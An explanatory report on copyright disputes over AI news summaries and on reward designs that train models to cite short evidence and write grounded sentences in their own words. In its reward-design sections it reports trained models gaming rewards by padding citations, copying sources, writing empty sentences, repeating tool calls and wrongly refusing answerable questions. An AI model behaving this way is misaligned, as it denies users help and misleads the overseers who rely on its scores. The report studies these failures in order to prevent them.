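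Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the publisher of the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024. Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that writes replies from web pages, and the complaint cites its invitation to users to "skip the links". Diab (2026), in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, finds that the suits against Perplexity and Cohere make much the same claims: that the companies copied articles into a database for retrieval, reproduced all or much of them in answers, replaced visits to the publishers' websites, and attributed false statements to the publishers. In August 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the Dow Jones case for lack of jurisdiction or to move it to California, leaving the copyright questions for later.

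Newer suits against Perplexity raise the question of who makes the copy when a user asks for it. CNN sued over its stories, videos and images, and Perplexity replied that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts (Varona, 2026, *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*). *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* argue that the company can't blame users for the outputs of a system it built (Moreno, 2026, *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs*). If the newspapers are right, a developer can't defend itself by saying that a user asked for the full text.

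An American judge has ruled differently on summaries of news and summaries of novels. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over summaries by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Diab quotes his reasoning that the summaries differed from the articles in "style, tone, length, and sentence structure", and arranged the facts differently, such as in bullet points. In October 2025 he allowed novelists to pursue a claim over detailed summaries of their books. A news summary consists mostly of facts, whereas a novelist invents the plot and characters, so a summary of a novel can take protected expression even if it shares no sentence with the book. In Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, experts discussing the suits over AI training said that news organisations must show either that chatbots use their prose or that the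 practice dilutes the market for human-made journalism.

Even a summary that resembles its source might be fair use, though no court had decided this by February 2026. Diab thinks the argument for fair use deserves more attention. According to this argument, AI search tools give the copying a new purpose because they not only shorten articles but also let people compare sources and ask further questions.

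The US Copyright Office was less receptive in its pre-publication report on generative AI training, released in May 2025. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative, meaning to serve a new purpose, when the system produces summaries or abridged versions of retrieved works, such as news articles, instead of links to them. The report doesn't bind judges, but this distinction gives designers some guidance, since a short quote with a link leaves readers a reason to open the source, and a complete retelling may not.

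Settlements may delay an answer on fair use. In December 2026, News Corp (the parent of Dow Jones) and the search company Brave ended their dispute over the alleged sale of news content to AI developers. TheWrap's *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (2026) notes that the case closed without a ruling on the question.

All these disputes concern text that a system fetches when someone asks a question. A model can also recite text memorised in training, and limits on quoting retrieved pages don't remove that risk. Google's lawyer conceded that the risk can't be completely ruled out in statistical systems, according to Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News.

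### Limits that developers publish

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models with downloadable weights, along with the instructions for their browsing tool. The instructions tell the model not to quote more than 10 words directly from the tool's output. They also tell it to cite sources by page and line number, so it can point to a long passage without reproducing it, and software can use the citation to take the reader to the passage.

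A ten-word quotation is often enough. For the Velden footbridge, the model could quote "after inspectors found rust in eleven of the twenty-four rods", ten words that contain nearly all the evidence for the answer. The limit is harder to follow for a contract clause or a dosage instruction, which may need quoting in full. It is also unclear from the wording whether the limit applies to each quotation or to the whole answer. If it applies to each, a model could obey the instruction and still reproduce 200 words in 20 quotations.

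OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, is more general. Since its first version in May 2024, it has included an instruction to respect creators' intellectual property rights while still trying to be helpful. It gives examples, such as a request for song lyrics, but no word limit.

The main Claude app instructions that Anthropic published in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contain no word limit for quotations. They leave out the separate instructions for tools such as web search, so they don't show how Anthropic limited quotations from retrieved pages.

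A limit of this kind is a developer's policy, and a model that follows it can still infringe copyright. OpenAI's ten-word limit doesn't come from a statute or a judgment, and the extracts in the Infopaq case were only eleven words long. A model may also learn during training to ignore an instruction in its prompt. The model that Pham and colleagues trained on the plain reward learned to copy, although it was instructed in its prompt to use its own words.

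### Four quantities to track

A designer can't compute whether a quotation is lawful, but can track what courts ask about. The first three quantities are word counts that a short program can make, and the fourth needs human judgment.

| Quantity | Why it matters in law | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Words per quote | The EU press right exempts only "very short extracts" | Many short quotes can add up to an article |
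| Total words per source | Courts consider everything a user took from a work | The same total can be a small part of a book or most of a news item |
| Share of the work | US courts weigh the amount against the whole | A tiny share can be the heart of the work |
| Whether the answer replaces reading the source | Market effect in the US, and the Advocate General's test in the EU | An answer can replace an article lawfully by giving only the facts |

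Suppose an answer quotes three passages of 40, 25 and 15 words from an article as long as the one about the dolphins, for a total of 80 words, or 14% of the article. If the developer then caps each quote at ten words and the model responds with twelve ten-word quotes, every quote meets the cap, but the total rises to 120 words, or 21%. A cap on quote length therefore needs to be paired with a cap on the total, and a developer can build both into the reward.

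The total should cover the whole conversation. Someone who asks ten follow-up questions about the same article might receive a different 50-word passage each time. Each answer would reproduce less than 9% of the article's 579 words, but together they would reproduce 86%. Before release, a developer can test for this by asking the system a series of questions about one article and combining the passages it returns. The result is also evidence of whether the system reproduces an article systematically, which one answer can't show.

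For the fourth quantity, reviewers can read an answer next to its source and judge separately whether someone with the user's question would still have a reason to open the source, and whether the reviewers themselves recognise the source's wording or arrangement in the answer. The answers that most need attention leave no reason to open the source and also contain recognisable wording or arrangement from it. A reward that penalised answers only for leaving no reason to open the source would be too broad, because a good factual answer often makes further reading unnecessary, and the model would learn to withhold facts it is free to give.

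Reviewers should check short quotes as well as long passages. A 12-word quote that reveals the finding of an investigation may harm a newspaper more than 60 words of background. An automatic word count would rank the background as worse, so the review sample shouldn't be limited to the answers with the most quoted words.

The limits also have to vary with the source. Copyright has expired in some works and never applied to US federal statutes, and open licences or a contract with a publisher may permit long extracts. Applying the limit for news to these sources would make answers worse without any legal benefit, particularly where exact wording matters. If the system records each source's publication date and the permission that covers it, the developer can set strict limits for recent news and looser ones for statutes. Keeping these records with the word counts would also give the developer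 evidence that its safeguards work and help it answer publishers who ask how a service has used their articles.

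## Limit the length of quoted evidence

Developers have reason to keep evidence quotes short, because long quotes can raise copyright problems and take readers longer to check. Rewarding a model for sufficient evidence, though, encourages longer quotes. Developers who want short quotes have to penalize length, but not so heavily that the model leaves out what the reader needs.

### Why rewarding sufficient evidence lengthens quotes

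Adding a sentence to sufficient evidence rarely lowers the model's reward, as GopherCite's rating rules showed. The extra sentence can also raise the expected reward when the model isn't sure which sentence it needs. Suppose a statement rests on one of two sentences, and the model thinks there is a 70% chance it's the first. Quoting only the first earns an expected reward of 0.7, while quoting both earns 1.

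Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, train models to select the parts of a long document needed to answer a question. They point out that a reward for recall alone would teach a model to select everything. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports a training run that used this kind of reward for a different task, calling chemistry tools. The reward counted how many of the necessary calls the model made and ignored all others. The model made 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats, when 3.15 would have been enough. In 97% of cases it used up its allowance of calls without answering. With a precision term in the reward, it made about three calls per question.

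### SelfCite and its test for necessary evidence

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) introduced a reward that tests whether evidence is necessary as well as sufficient. The model writes a statement and then lists the numbers of the sentences in its context that support it. Software looks up those sentences by number, so the model can't misquote them, but it can list too many.

The reward comes from the model's own probabilities. Let $r$ be the statement, $C$ the whole context, $E$ the cited sentences and $C \setminus E$ the context without them. The first term measures how much less probable the statement becomes when the cited sentences are missing:

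$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The second measures how well the statement's probability holds up when the model sees only the cited sentences:

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

When the two are added, $\log p(r \mid C)$ cancels out:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Neither of the remaining terms penalizes extra sentences. If the cited sentences already make the statement probable, adding another rarely makes it less probable, so $\log p(r \mid E)$ stays about the same. Moving that sentence out of the remaining context can only remove clues, so $\log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$ usually stays the same or falls, and a fall raises the reward. The necessity test applies to the cited sentences as a group, so a group with one necessary sentence passes no matter how many others it contains.

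The over-quoted answer about the Velden footbridge shows the effect. Only the second sentence of the source is needed, but the third says that repairs will take three years, which makes rust a little easier to guess. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Cited | $p(r \mid E)$ | $p(r \mid C \setminus E)$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second sentence | 0.20 | 0.010 | 3.00 |
| All three sentences | 0.20 | 0.005 | 3.69 |

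The over-quoted version scores higher. This also happens when a document repeats a fact, because the model lowers $p(r \mid C \setminus E)$ by citing every repetition.

The formula does penalize citing sentences that make the statement less probable. Chuang and colleagues note that a distracting citation can lower $p(r \mid E)$. Contrary evidence has the same effect. If the source went on to report that a second inspection had found no rust, citing that sentence would lower $p(r \mid E)$, and leaving it uncited would lower $p(r \mid C \setminus E)$. Both effects favor leaving the sentence out, even though it is the one the reader most needs.

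### What happened to citation length

Chuang and colleagues tested the reward on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned from examples how to cite. For each statement, they sampled ten citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They excluded citations of more than 384 tokens unless the citation was a single sentence. GPT-4o then judged recall (how fully the cited text supported the statement) and precision (whether each cited passage supported it). In the table, these scores are for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, and the lengths are averages over five datasets.

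| How the citation was chosen | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First citation the model wrote | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Longest | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Highest reward, 256-token cap | 65.8 | 78.8 | 66.4 | 84.5 |
| Highest reward, 384-token cap | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| Highest reward, 512-token cap | 67.0 | 82.2 | 68.5 | 99.2 |
| Highest reward, no cap | 67.9 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 121.9 |

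Choosing the longest citation raised recall by 5.7 points, almost as much as the 6.4 points from the reward with its usual cap. Recall alone hardly distinguishes the two methods, but choosing the longest citation lowered precision, while the reward raised it.

Without a cap, the citations with the highest reward were 31% longer than with the 384-token cap, but F1 was only 0.7 points lower. The reward therefore favours longer citations when their length isn't capped. Length doesn't explain the whole improvement, though, because with the 256-token cap, citations were about as long as the model's first attempts and F1 was still 2.3 points higher.

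Selection can make citations only as long as the longest one the model has already written. Chuang and colleagues had an average of 4.8 different candidates per statement after removing duplicates. Training can make a model write citations much longer than any of these candidates.

They trained the model on pairs of answers using SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version. The answers in each pair contained the same statements, but the preferred answer had the citations with the highest reward and the rejected one had the model's first citations. Since the preferred citations tended to be slightly longer, the model could learn simply to cite more text.

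Length balancing removes that clue. If the preferred answer cites five sentences for a statement and the rejected one cites three, a program adds two random nearby sentences to the rejected citation. If the rejected answer cites more, the program deletes some of its citations at random. Both answers then cite the same number of sentences, so the model can learn from the pair only which sentences to cite.

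| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 examples, not balanced | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| 1,000 examples, balanced | 62.5 | 78.9 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
| 2,000 examples, balanced | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 4,000 examples, balanced | 68.5 | 80.4 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
| 8,000 examples, balanced | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

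Training without balancing made the citations 83% longer and lowered F1. With balancing, the same number of examples raised F1 by 7.4 points. But citations still grew with every increase in the training data, and after 8,000 examples they were more than twice their original length, with almost no gain in F1.

Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the training method. The pairs come from earlier answers, and SimPO has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, so a longer run can exaggerate small biases in the data. One such bias may arise because the program matches the number of sentences, not words, so the preferred citations could still contain longer sentences. Balancing also only stops the pairs from teaching the model that longer is better, so making it prefer shorter citations requires a penalty for length.

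### A cap or a graded cost

Suppose a source has 20 sentences of equal length and a statement needs one of them. The model quotes that sentence and three others. This is how several designs would score the quote:

| Design | Needed sentence alone | All four sentences | Tested in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Hard cap of three sentences | 1 | 0 | Yes, but not in isolation |
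| Graded length cost | 1 | 0.8 | Yes, but not in isolation |
| Overlap with marked evidence, F2 | 1 | 0.625 | Yes |
| Overlap with marked evidence, F1 | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Overlap with marked evidence, intersection over union | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Share of sentences left after removing the surplus | 1 | 0.25 | Only in a related form |

A hard cap is the easiest limit to build, but it doesn't penalize extra text until the quote reaches the cap. SelfCite's cap is more than four times the model's average citation length, so it removes extreme cases but still allows a lot of padding. A much lower cap would reject statements that need long evidence, such as a contract clause with several conditions.

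As with the copyright limits, a cap on the length of each quote needs a cap on the number of quotes, or the model can switch to many short ones. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) uses both caps for a model that collects evidence from long documents. Any item above a maximum length is invalid, and the model can keep at most six items, which is the largest number that any training question needed.

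The system shouldn't cut an overlong quote down to the limit and then score what is left. *CoRe* (2026) describes this mistake in a model that rewrites queries for video search. The reward was based only on the part of each query within the limit, so the model wasn't penalized for anything beyond it. The developers added a factor that shrinks the reward as a query exceeds its target length, and a separate penalty for hitting the limit. Truncating quoted evidence can also mislead the reader by removing a condition, such as a clause that begins with "unless".

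A graded cost avoids the sudden jump from free to forbidden. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a system called EviOmni with GRPO to reason about retrieved passages and then extract the evidence. With $L_E$ for the length of the evidence and $L_P$ for the length of the passages, the length reward is

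$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_E / L_P \le 0.1 \\ (1 - L_E/L_P)^{\gamma} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward falls. In the example, four sentences are 20% of the source, so with $\gamma = 1$ they earn a reward of 0.8. Shortening the evidence below 10% of the source does not raise the reward, which removes the incentive to shrink it to nothing. The 10% allowance suits EviOmni, whose five passages total about 500 words, but it would permit a 2,000-word quote from a 20,000-word report. A limit in words is therefore safer when sources vary in length.

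The length of the evidence directly accounts for only 5% of EviOmni's total reward, while 80% depends on correct answers. Quoting four sentences instead of one therefore lowers the reward by just 0.01. But this small difference can still have a strong effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If half the answers in a group quote one sentence, the other half quote four, and they are otherwise equal, their advantages are +1 and −1, respectively. Zhao and colleagues prevented this by never dividing by a standard deviation below 0.1, which shrinks the advantages to +0.05 and −0.05.

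The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter EviOmni model shortened passages for everyday factual questions by a factor of about 38, to roughly 13 words. Another model answered 41.1% of the questions correctly from this evidence, compared with 42.0% from the full passages. The larger EviOmni model kept about twice as much text. Very short evidence can therefore be enough for a machine to answer simple questions. It's unclear how much of the compression came from the length reward, because the researchers compared different answer rewards but didn't compare runs with and without a length reward. The reward also didn't check whether the evidence was verbatim.

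Short evidence can omit clues. In a preliminary experiment with a 100-token limit, the evidence contained the correct answer to 70.8% of questions when the model extracted it directly and 75.2% when the model reasoned first. Reasoning at length before choosing a short quote may therefore prevent some omissions, and the reader doesn't have to see the reasoning.

### Overlap with evidence that people have marked

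If annotators have marked the necessary evidence, a reward can penalise missing and surplus sentences together. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models with GRPO to search for evidence and decide whether it supports or refutes a claim. The evidence reward is intersection over union, the number of items that both the model and the annotators selected, divided by the number that either selected:

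$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \frac{|E_{\text{model}} \cap E_{\text{marked}}|}{|E_{\text{model}} \cup E_{\text{marked}}|}$$

If a quote has four sentences and only one is necessary, its precision is 1/4. F1 is more lenient. With a recall of 1, the quote's F1 is $2 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4$. Chen and colleagues use F2, which gives recall more weight and is 0.625 for the same quote.

It is more useful to compare what each score encourages when the model is unsure. Suppose again that a statement rests on one of two sentences, and that quoting only the wrong one earns nothing. Quoting a single sentence then gives a higher expected score only if the model's confidence in that sentence is higher than the score for quoting both.

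| Reward | Score for quoting both | Confidence needed to quote only one |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 1 | Quoting one never pays more |
| F2 | 0.83 | 83% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 50% |

A developer can choose the score by deciding how much risk of leaving something out to accept for a shorter quote. Choosing 50% would be reckless for a dosage instruction.

Veri-R1's total reward discourages dropping sentences more than its evidence reward alone does. For a correct verdict of "support" or "refute", the model also earns 2 points if it has cited all the marked evidence, 1 point if it has cited more than half, and none otherwise. With a further point for correct formatting, citing both sentences earns 3.5, citing only the right one earns 4, and citing only the wrong one earns 1. Dropping a sentence therefore raises the expected reward only if there is more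 than an 83% chance that it is the wrong one, the same threshold as with F2.

Training reduced padding. He and colleagues report how often the model reached the correct verdict with all the marked evidence, and how often it did so without extra evidence. The difference is roughly the share of claims where the evidence was complete but padded. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on FEVER, 60% of the complete answers were padded before training and 12% after. The figure also fell on the other four datasets, for instance from 30% to 20% on FEVEROUS, where claims may need evidence from tables as well as text. When the researchers removed the evidence reward, the overlap between the model's evidence and the marked evidence rose for about 40 training steps and then declined.

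*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to wording instead of sentence numbers. The model first decides whether the retrieved text can answer the question. If it correctly decides that the text can, the reward includes ROUGE-L F1, which balances the ROUGE-L precision of the model's evidence against the share of the marked words that the evidence covers. In the footbridge example, quoting all 54 words when annotators had marked 22 would give an F1 of 0.58.

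With a 4-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, the average overlap with the marked evidence was 70.4% when training used ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit, but only 21.8% when it rewarded exact matches in both the evidence and the answer. The share of exactly correct answers was about the same (65.2% and 66.6%), so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the difference. Slightly altered quotes also earn partial credit, so a system that shows the evidence to readers still needs a separate check that quotes are verbatim.

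The main drawback of both systems is that they need marked evidence, which is expensive and not always unique. *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (2024) defines a minimal group as evidence that fully supports a claim and contains nothing redundant, and shows that a claim can have several such groups. If sentences 1 and 2 form one group and sentences 2 and 3 another, a model that cites the second group when annotators marked the first scores only 1/3 on intersection over union, although its evidence is just as good. GRACE takes the highest score over all marked alternatives, which solves the problem if the annotators marked every valid group. He et al. kept only the training claims for which GPT-4o chose exactly the marked evidence, about 70% of them. This probably removed many ambiguous cases, but a deployed model will still encounter them.

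### Remove sentences until support fails

Without marked evidence, a developer could have a language model judge the evidence's relevance, but the model has to judge each piece separately. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, joins all the snippets cited for a claim and checks whether the combined text supports the claim and is relevant to it. One good snippet and three useless ones could therefore pass both tests.

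A program can find unnecessary sentences by removing them one at a time from everything the model quoted for a statement. If the support checker still accepts the statement, the sentence stays out. Otherwise, the program puts it back. If extra sentences never reduce support, one pass leaves sufficient evidence with nothing redundant. The reward can then be the fraction of quoted words that remain. For the over-quoted answer about the footbridge, the program would remove the first and third sentences and keep 22 of 54 words, for a score of 0.41.

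This exact reward is only a proposal, but Gao and Marttinen trained models with a related one. MAVEN's model can add evidence to a list, drop it, and explain how two items fit together. A separate model measures how much the list raises the probability of the correct answer. An added item earns credit if it raised that probability when the model added it, or if removing it from the final list would lower the probability. Dropping an item earns a positive reward if the correct answer becomes more probable and a negative reward if it becomes less probable. A useless item earns about zero, and since training compares it with other additions for the same question, the model learns to add fewer like it.

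The researchers compared MAVEN's reward with one for correct answers and for the F1 between the model's evidence and the marked evidence. On 150 test questions, the F1 reward helped a 14-billion-parameter model find the necessary passages, but the model kept relatively many misleading ones. MAVEN's model found over 85% of the necessary passages and kept far fewer misleading ones. Without the reward for dropping evidence, it kept more misleading passages than any other version of MAVEN. The method needs a known correct answer for every training question, so it doesn't transfer directly to open-ended explanations, where a support checker would have to replace the correct answer.

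The program deletes text until the checker would only just accept what is left, so if the checker is too lenient, the remaining quote may not convince a person. Requiring a probability of support above the usual one half would leave some margin for such errors.

A minimal quote can also be a misleading fragment, like the footbridge sentence with its unexplained "it". Software could show the preceding sentence in grey without counting it towards the model's quote. Losing contrary evidence is a more serious problem, as it is for SelfCite. The program would always delete such evidence, because the statement looks better supported without it.

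A developer could guard against this by running the checker twice, once on the short quote and once on the quote with its surrounding paragraph. The statement would have to pass both checks to earn the reward, but the length penalty would apply only to the short quote. The model could then save the reader time by quoting less, but it would gain nothing by leaving out a sentence that contradicts the statement.

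## Pay for supported sentences in the model's own words

Keeping evidence quotes short doesn't stop a model from pasting source text into the answer itself. To prevent that, the reward has to differ between sentences the model wrote and sentences it copied. Pham and colleagues first tried two simpler fixes to the plain reward for supported sentences, but both left the model with other shortcuts.

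### Why a KL penalty and a copy penalty failed

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA test questions. The run with the copy penalty kept the KL penalty as well.

| Training | Copy share | Words per answer | Vacuous share | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Plain reward | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
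| With a copy penalty too | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The KL penalty kept copying at about its original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote shorter, emptier answers. The reason is that the penalty discourages every change in the model alike, good or bad. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $\pi_0$ the untrained model, the ideal result of training is

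$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Pham and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$, the usual value for GRPO. At that value, an answer with a reward of 1 gains a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, over an answer with a reward of 0.8. A penalty ten times as strong would reduce the factor to about 1.6, whether the model had earned the extra 0.2 by copying, refusing or being more accurate. These numbers are only a guide, because GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group. Pham and colleagues didn't test a stronger penalty.

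The shortcut that grew varied by model. The smaller Qwen model declined more questions, with its average rate across five question sets rising from 5.3% to 43.9%. The two Llama models copied more instead. The smaller one's copy share on ASQA rose from 49.3% to 57.9%.

The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the answer's copy share $c(y)$ from the reward:

$$R(y) - \lambda\, c(y)$$

A fully copied answer has an expected reward $s_c - s_a$ higher than a fully authored one, where $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the support rates of copied and authored sentences. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to this difference, which should cancel the incentive to copy. The difference was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B on the training questions and ranged from 0.077 to 0.123 for the other models.

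A single $\lambda$ can't cancel the incentive to copy on every dataset. In the untrained model's samples, the support rate for copied sentences exceeded the rate for authored ones by 0.111 on ASQA and 0.043 on RAGTruth, so with $\lambda = 0.071$ copying would still raise the reward on ASQA but lower it on RAGTruth. The larger problem is that the penalty made refusing the best option. At the support rates measured on ASQA, a fully authored answer earns 0.847 on average and a fully copied one earns $0.958 - 0.071 = 0.887$. A reply that the passages do not contain the answer copies nothing, so it earns 1 if the checker accepts it. A larger $\lambda$ would only increase the advantage of refusing over copying. The checker must have accepted many refusals, since the trained model declined most questions and still had 92.0% of its sentences marked as supported. It probably accepts them from the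 question alone too, which would explain why the vacuous share rose along with the refusals.

Many of these refusals were wrong. Across all four models, a judge model found that the passages answered at least part of the question in 47.2% of the refusals under the copy penalty. Yet the error rate among the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself fell from 5.1% to 1.5% on ASQA, the lowest of any method. A developer who looked only at copy share and error rate would have picked the model that declined almost two thirds of the questions.

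### How Authored-Sentence Credit works

The method that Pham and colleagues propose instead, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes what earns a reward and what GRPO compares. It gives each sentence $y_s$ a credit that is the product of three tests:

$$r_s = \mathbf{1}\left[c(y_s) < \tfrac12\right] \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[g(y_s, q) < \kappa\right] \cdot \phi\bigl(g(y_s, P)\bigr)$$

The first factor is 0 if the sentence is copied and 1 otherwise. The next is 0 if the sentence is vacuous, meaning that the checker $g$ accepts it from the question $q$ alone. The last depends on how confident the checker is that the passages $P$ support the sentence. Because the factors multiply, a sentence that fails any one test gets no credit.

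For the support test, ASC uses a graded credit instead of a simple pass or fail:

$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln \kappa}\right\}$$

With the threshold $\kappa$ at one half, this equals $1 + \log_2 p$ for any probability $p$ above the threshold. A sentence earns nothing when $p$ is 0.5, 0.26 at 0.6, 0.49 at 0.7, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 when $p = 1$. Under a pass-or-fail credit, the model would gain nothing by raising a sentence's probability from 0.51 to 0.99.

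ASC then compares sentences with sentences. It takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the credits of all the sentences in all the answers sampled for a question, and gives each sentence the advantage

$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Suppose a model writes two answers to the question of why the town of Velden closed its footbridge. The checker's probabilities here are invented.

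| Answer | Sentence | Kind | Checker | Credit | ASC advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Velden closed its footbridge. | Vacuous | 0.99 | 0 | −0.77 | +1 |
| A | The council closed it in March 2019 after inspectors found rust in eleven of the twenty-four rods that hold up the deck. | Copied | 0.99 | 0 | −0.77 | +1 |
| A | Nearly half of the rods carrying the deck had rusted. | Grounded | 0.70 | 0.49 | +0.63 | +1 |
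| B | An inspection had turned up rust in the rods. | Grounded | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.68 | −1 |
| B | The bridge was about to collapse. | Unsupported | 0.10 | 0 | −0.77 | −1 |

The credits have a mean of 0.267 and a standard deviation of 0.346. Under GRPO with the plain reward, answer A gets a reward of 1 and answer B gets one half, so training reinforces the vacuous and copied sentences in A and discourages the grounded sentence in B. ASC reinforces only the two grounded sentences.

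In any group, a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence has the lowest possible credit, so its advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit and zero if none does. A grounded sentence can also have a negative advantage, as one with a credit of 0.49 would in a group where most sentences earned 0.9. The example also shows a drawback of grading by confidence. "Nearly half" is more informative than "rust in the rods", but it earns less credit because the checker assigns the arithmetic lower confidence.

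Each token gets its sentence's advantage. The token that ends the answer gets an advantage of zero, so training doesn't directly reward stopping early. ASC adds one call to the checker for each authored sentence and needs no extra model.

To test the comparison itself, Pham and colleagues used pass-or-fail credit and calculated both whole-answer and single-sentence advantages for about 22,000 sentences from untrained models. The whole-answer advantages correlated at 0.07 with a second checker's verdicts on the sentences, and the single-sentence advantages at 0.21. Both correlations are low, but the single-sentence advantages are clearly more informative about which sentences are reliable.

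### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained four models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested the models on new questions from both sets and on three sets they had not used in training, ClapNQ, ELI5 and the expert-curated ExpertQA. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the error rate of authored sentences fell by a median of 38%, according to the judge model, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%, according to a second checker. The error rate fell slightly more on the three new sets than on the two used in training. The table gives averages over the five sets, before and after training.

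| Model | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 28% → 13% | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 26% → 13% | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 24% → 14% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 20% → 14% | 4.3% → 2.5% |

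The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 of the 20 combinations and didn't rise significantly in any. This count matters because a model that writes more can make more mistakes per answer even if its error rate falls.

ASC stands out more for the supported sentences that models wrote in their own words than for its accuracy. Rewarding each sentence for support alone led to a lower average error rate than ASC in three of the four models, but it increased copying in all four and added at most 0.3 supported authored sentences per answer. A developer who cares only about accuracy has little reason to prefer ASC.

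Human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences after training, but the drop was smaller than the judge model found. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators checked one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from after it, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a drop of a quarter. For the same model and question set, the judge model found a 38% drop, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The judge counted a sentence as an error only if it gave almost no probability to the sentence being supported, so the true error rates are probably higher than those in the table.

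Two judge models compared whole answers and showed no clear preference between ASC and the untrained models. ASC won 51.0% of comparisons with one judge and 49.1% with the other, counting ties as half a win. It won more often against the KL penalty (56.4% and 55.9%) and the copy penalty (64.6% and 68.9%). The human annotators compared 75 pairs of answers from ASC and the untrained models. They preferred ASC in 22 pairs and the untrained model in 12, and called the rest ties. With so few decided pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

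The answers contained many more supported sentences but weren't clearly better, probably in part because some of those sentences replaced copied ones that had the same content. Where the datasets included reference answers, the share of key points that the models' answers conveyed rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%.

### What each part of the method contributes

Pham and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with one part of ASC changed at a time. These figures are averages over the five question sets.

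| Version | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences | Copy share | Vacuous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% |
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| No vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| One advantage per answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Pass-or-fail credit | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |

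Without the copy test, the model copied more than it had before training, but the sentences it wrote itself had fewer errors than under full ASC. A model that is free to copy can leave the riskiest statements in the source's words, which would make the sentences it writes itself look more reliable. The copy test prevents this, which may explain why the error rate was slightly higher under full ASC.

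Dropping the vacuity test brought back some empty sentences, and errors on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. The increase in errors is harder to explain, but it may have happened because a sentence that restates the question can repeat an assumption the passages don't confirm.

The version with one advantage per answer matters in practice because many teams' training software assigns advantages that way. It added up the credits in each answer, so every additional grounded sentence raised the reward. It led to the most supported authored sentences of any version and kept copying below the original level, though it made more errors than full ASC. Changing the credit alone is therefore worthwhile even if a team can't change how the software compares answers.

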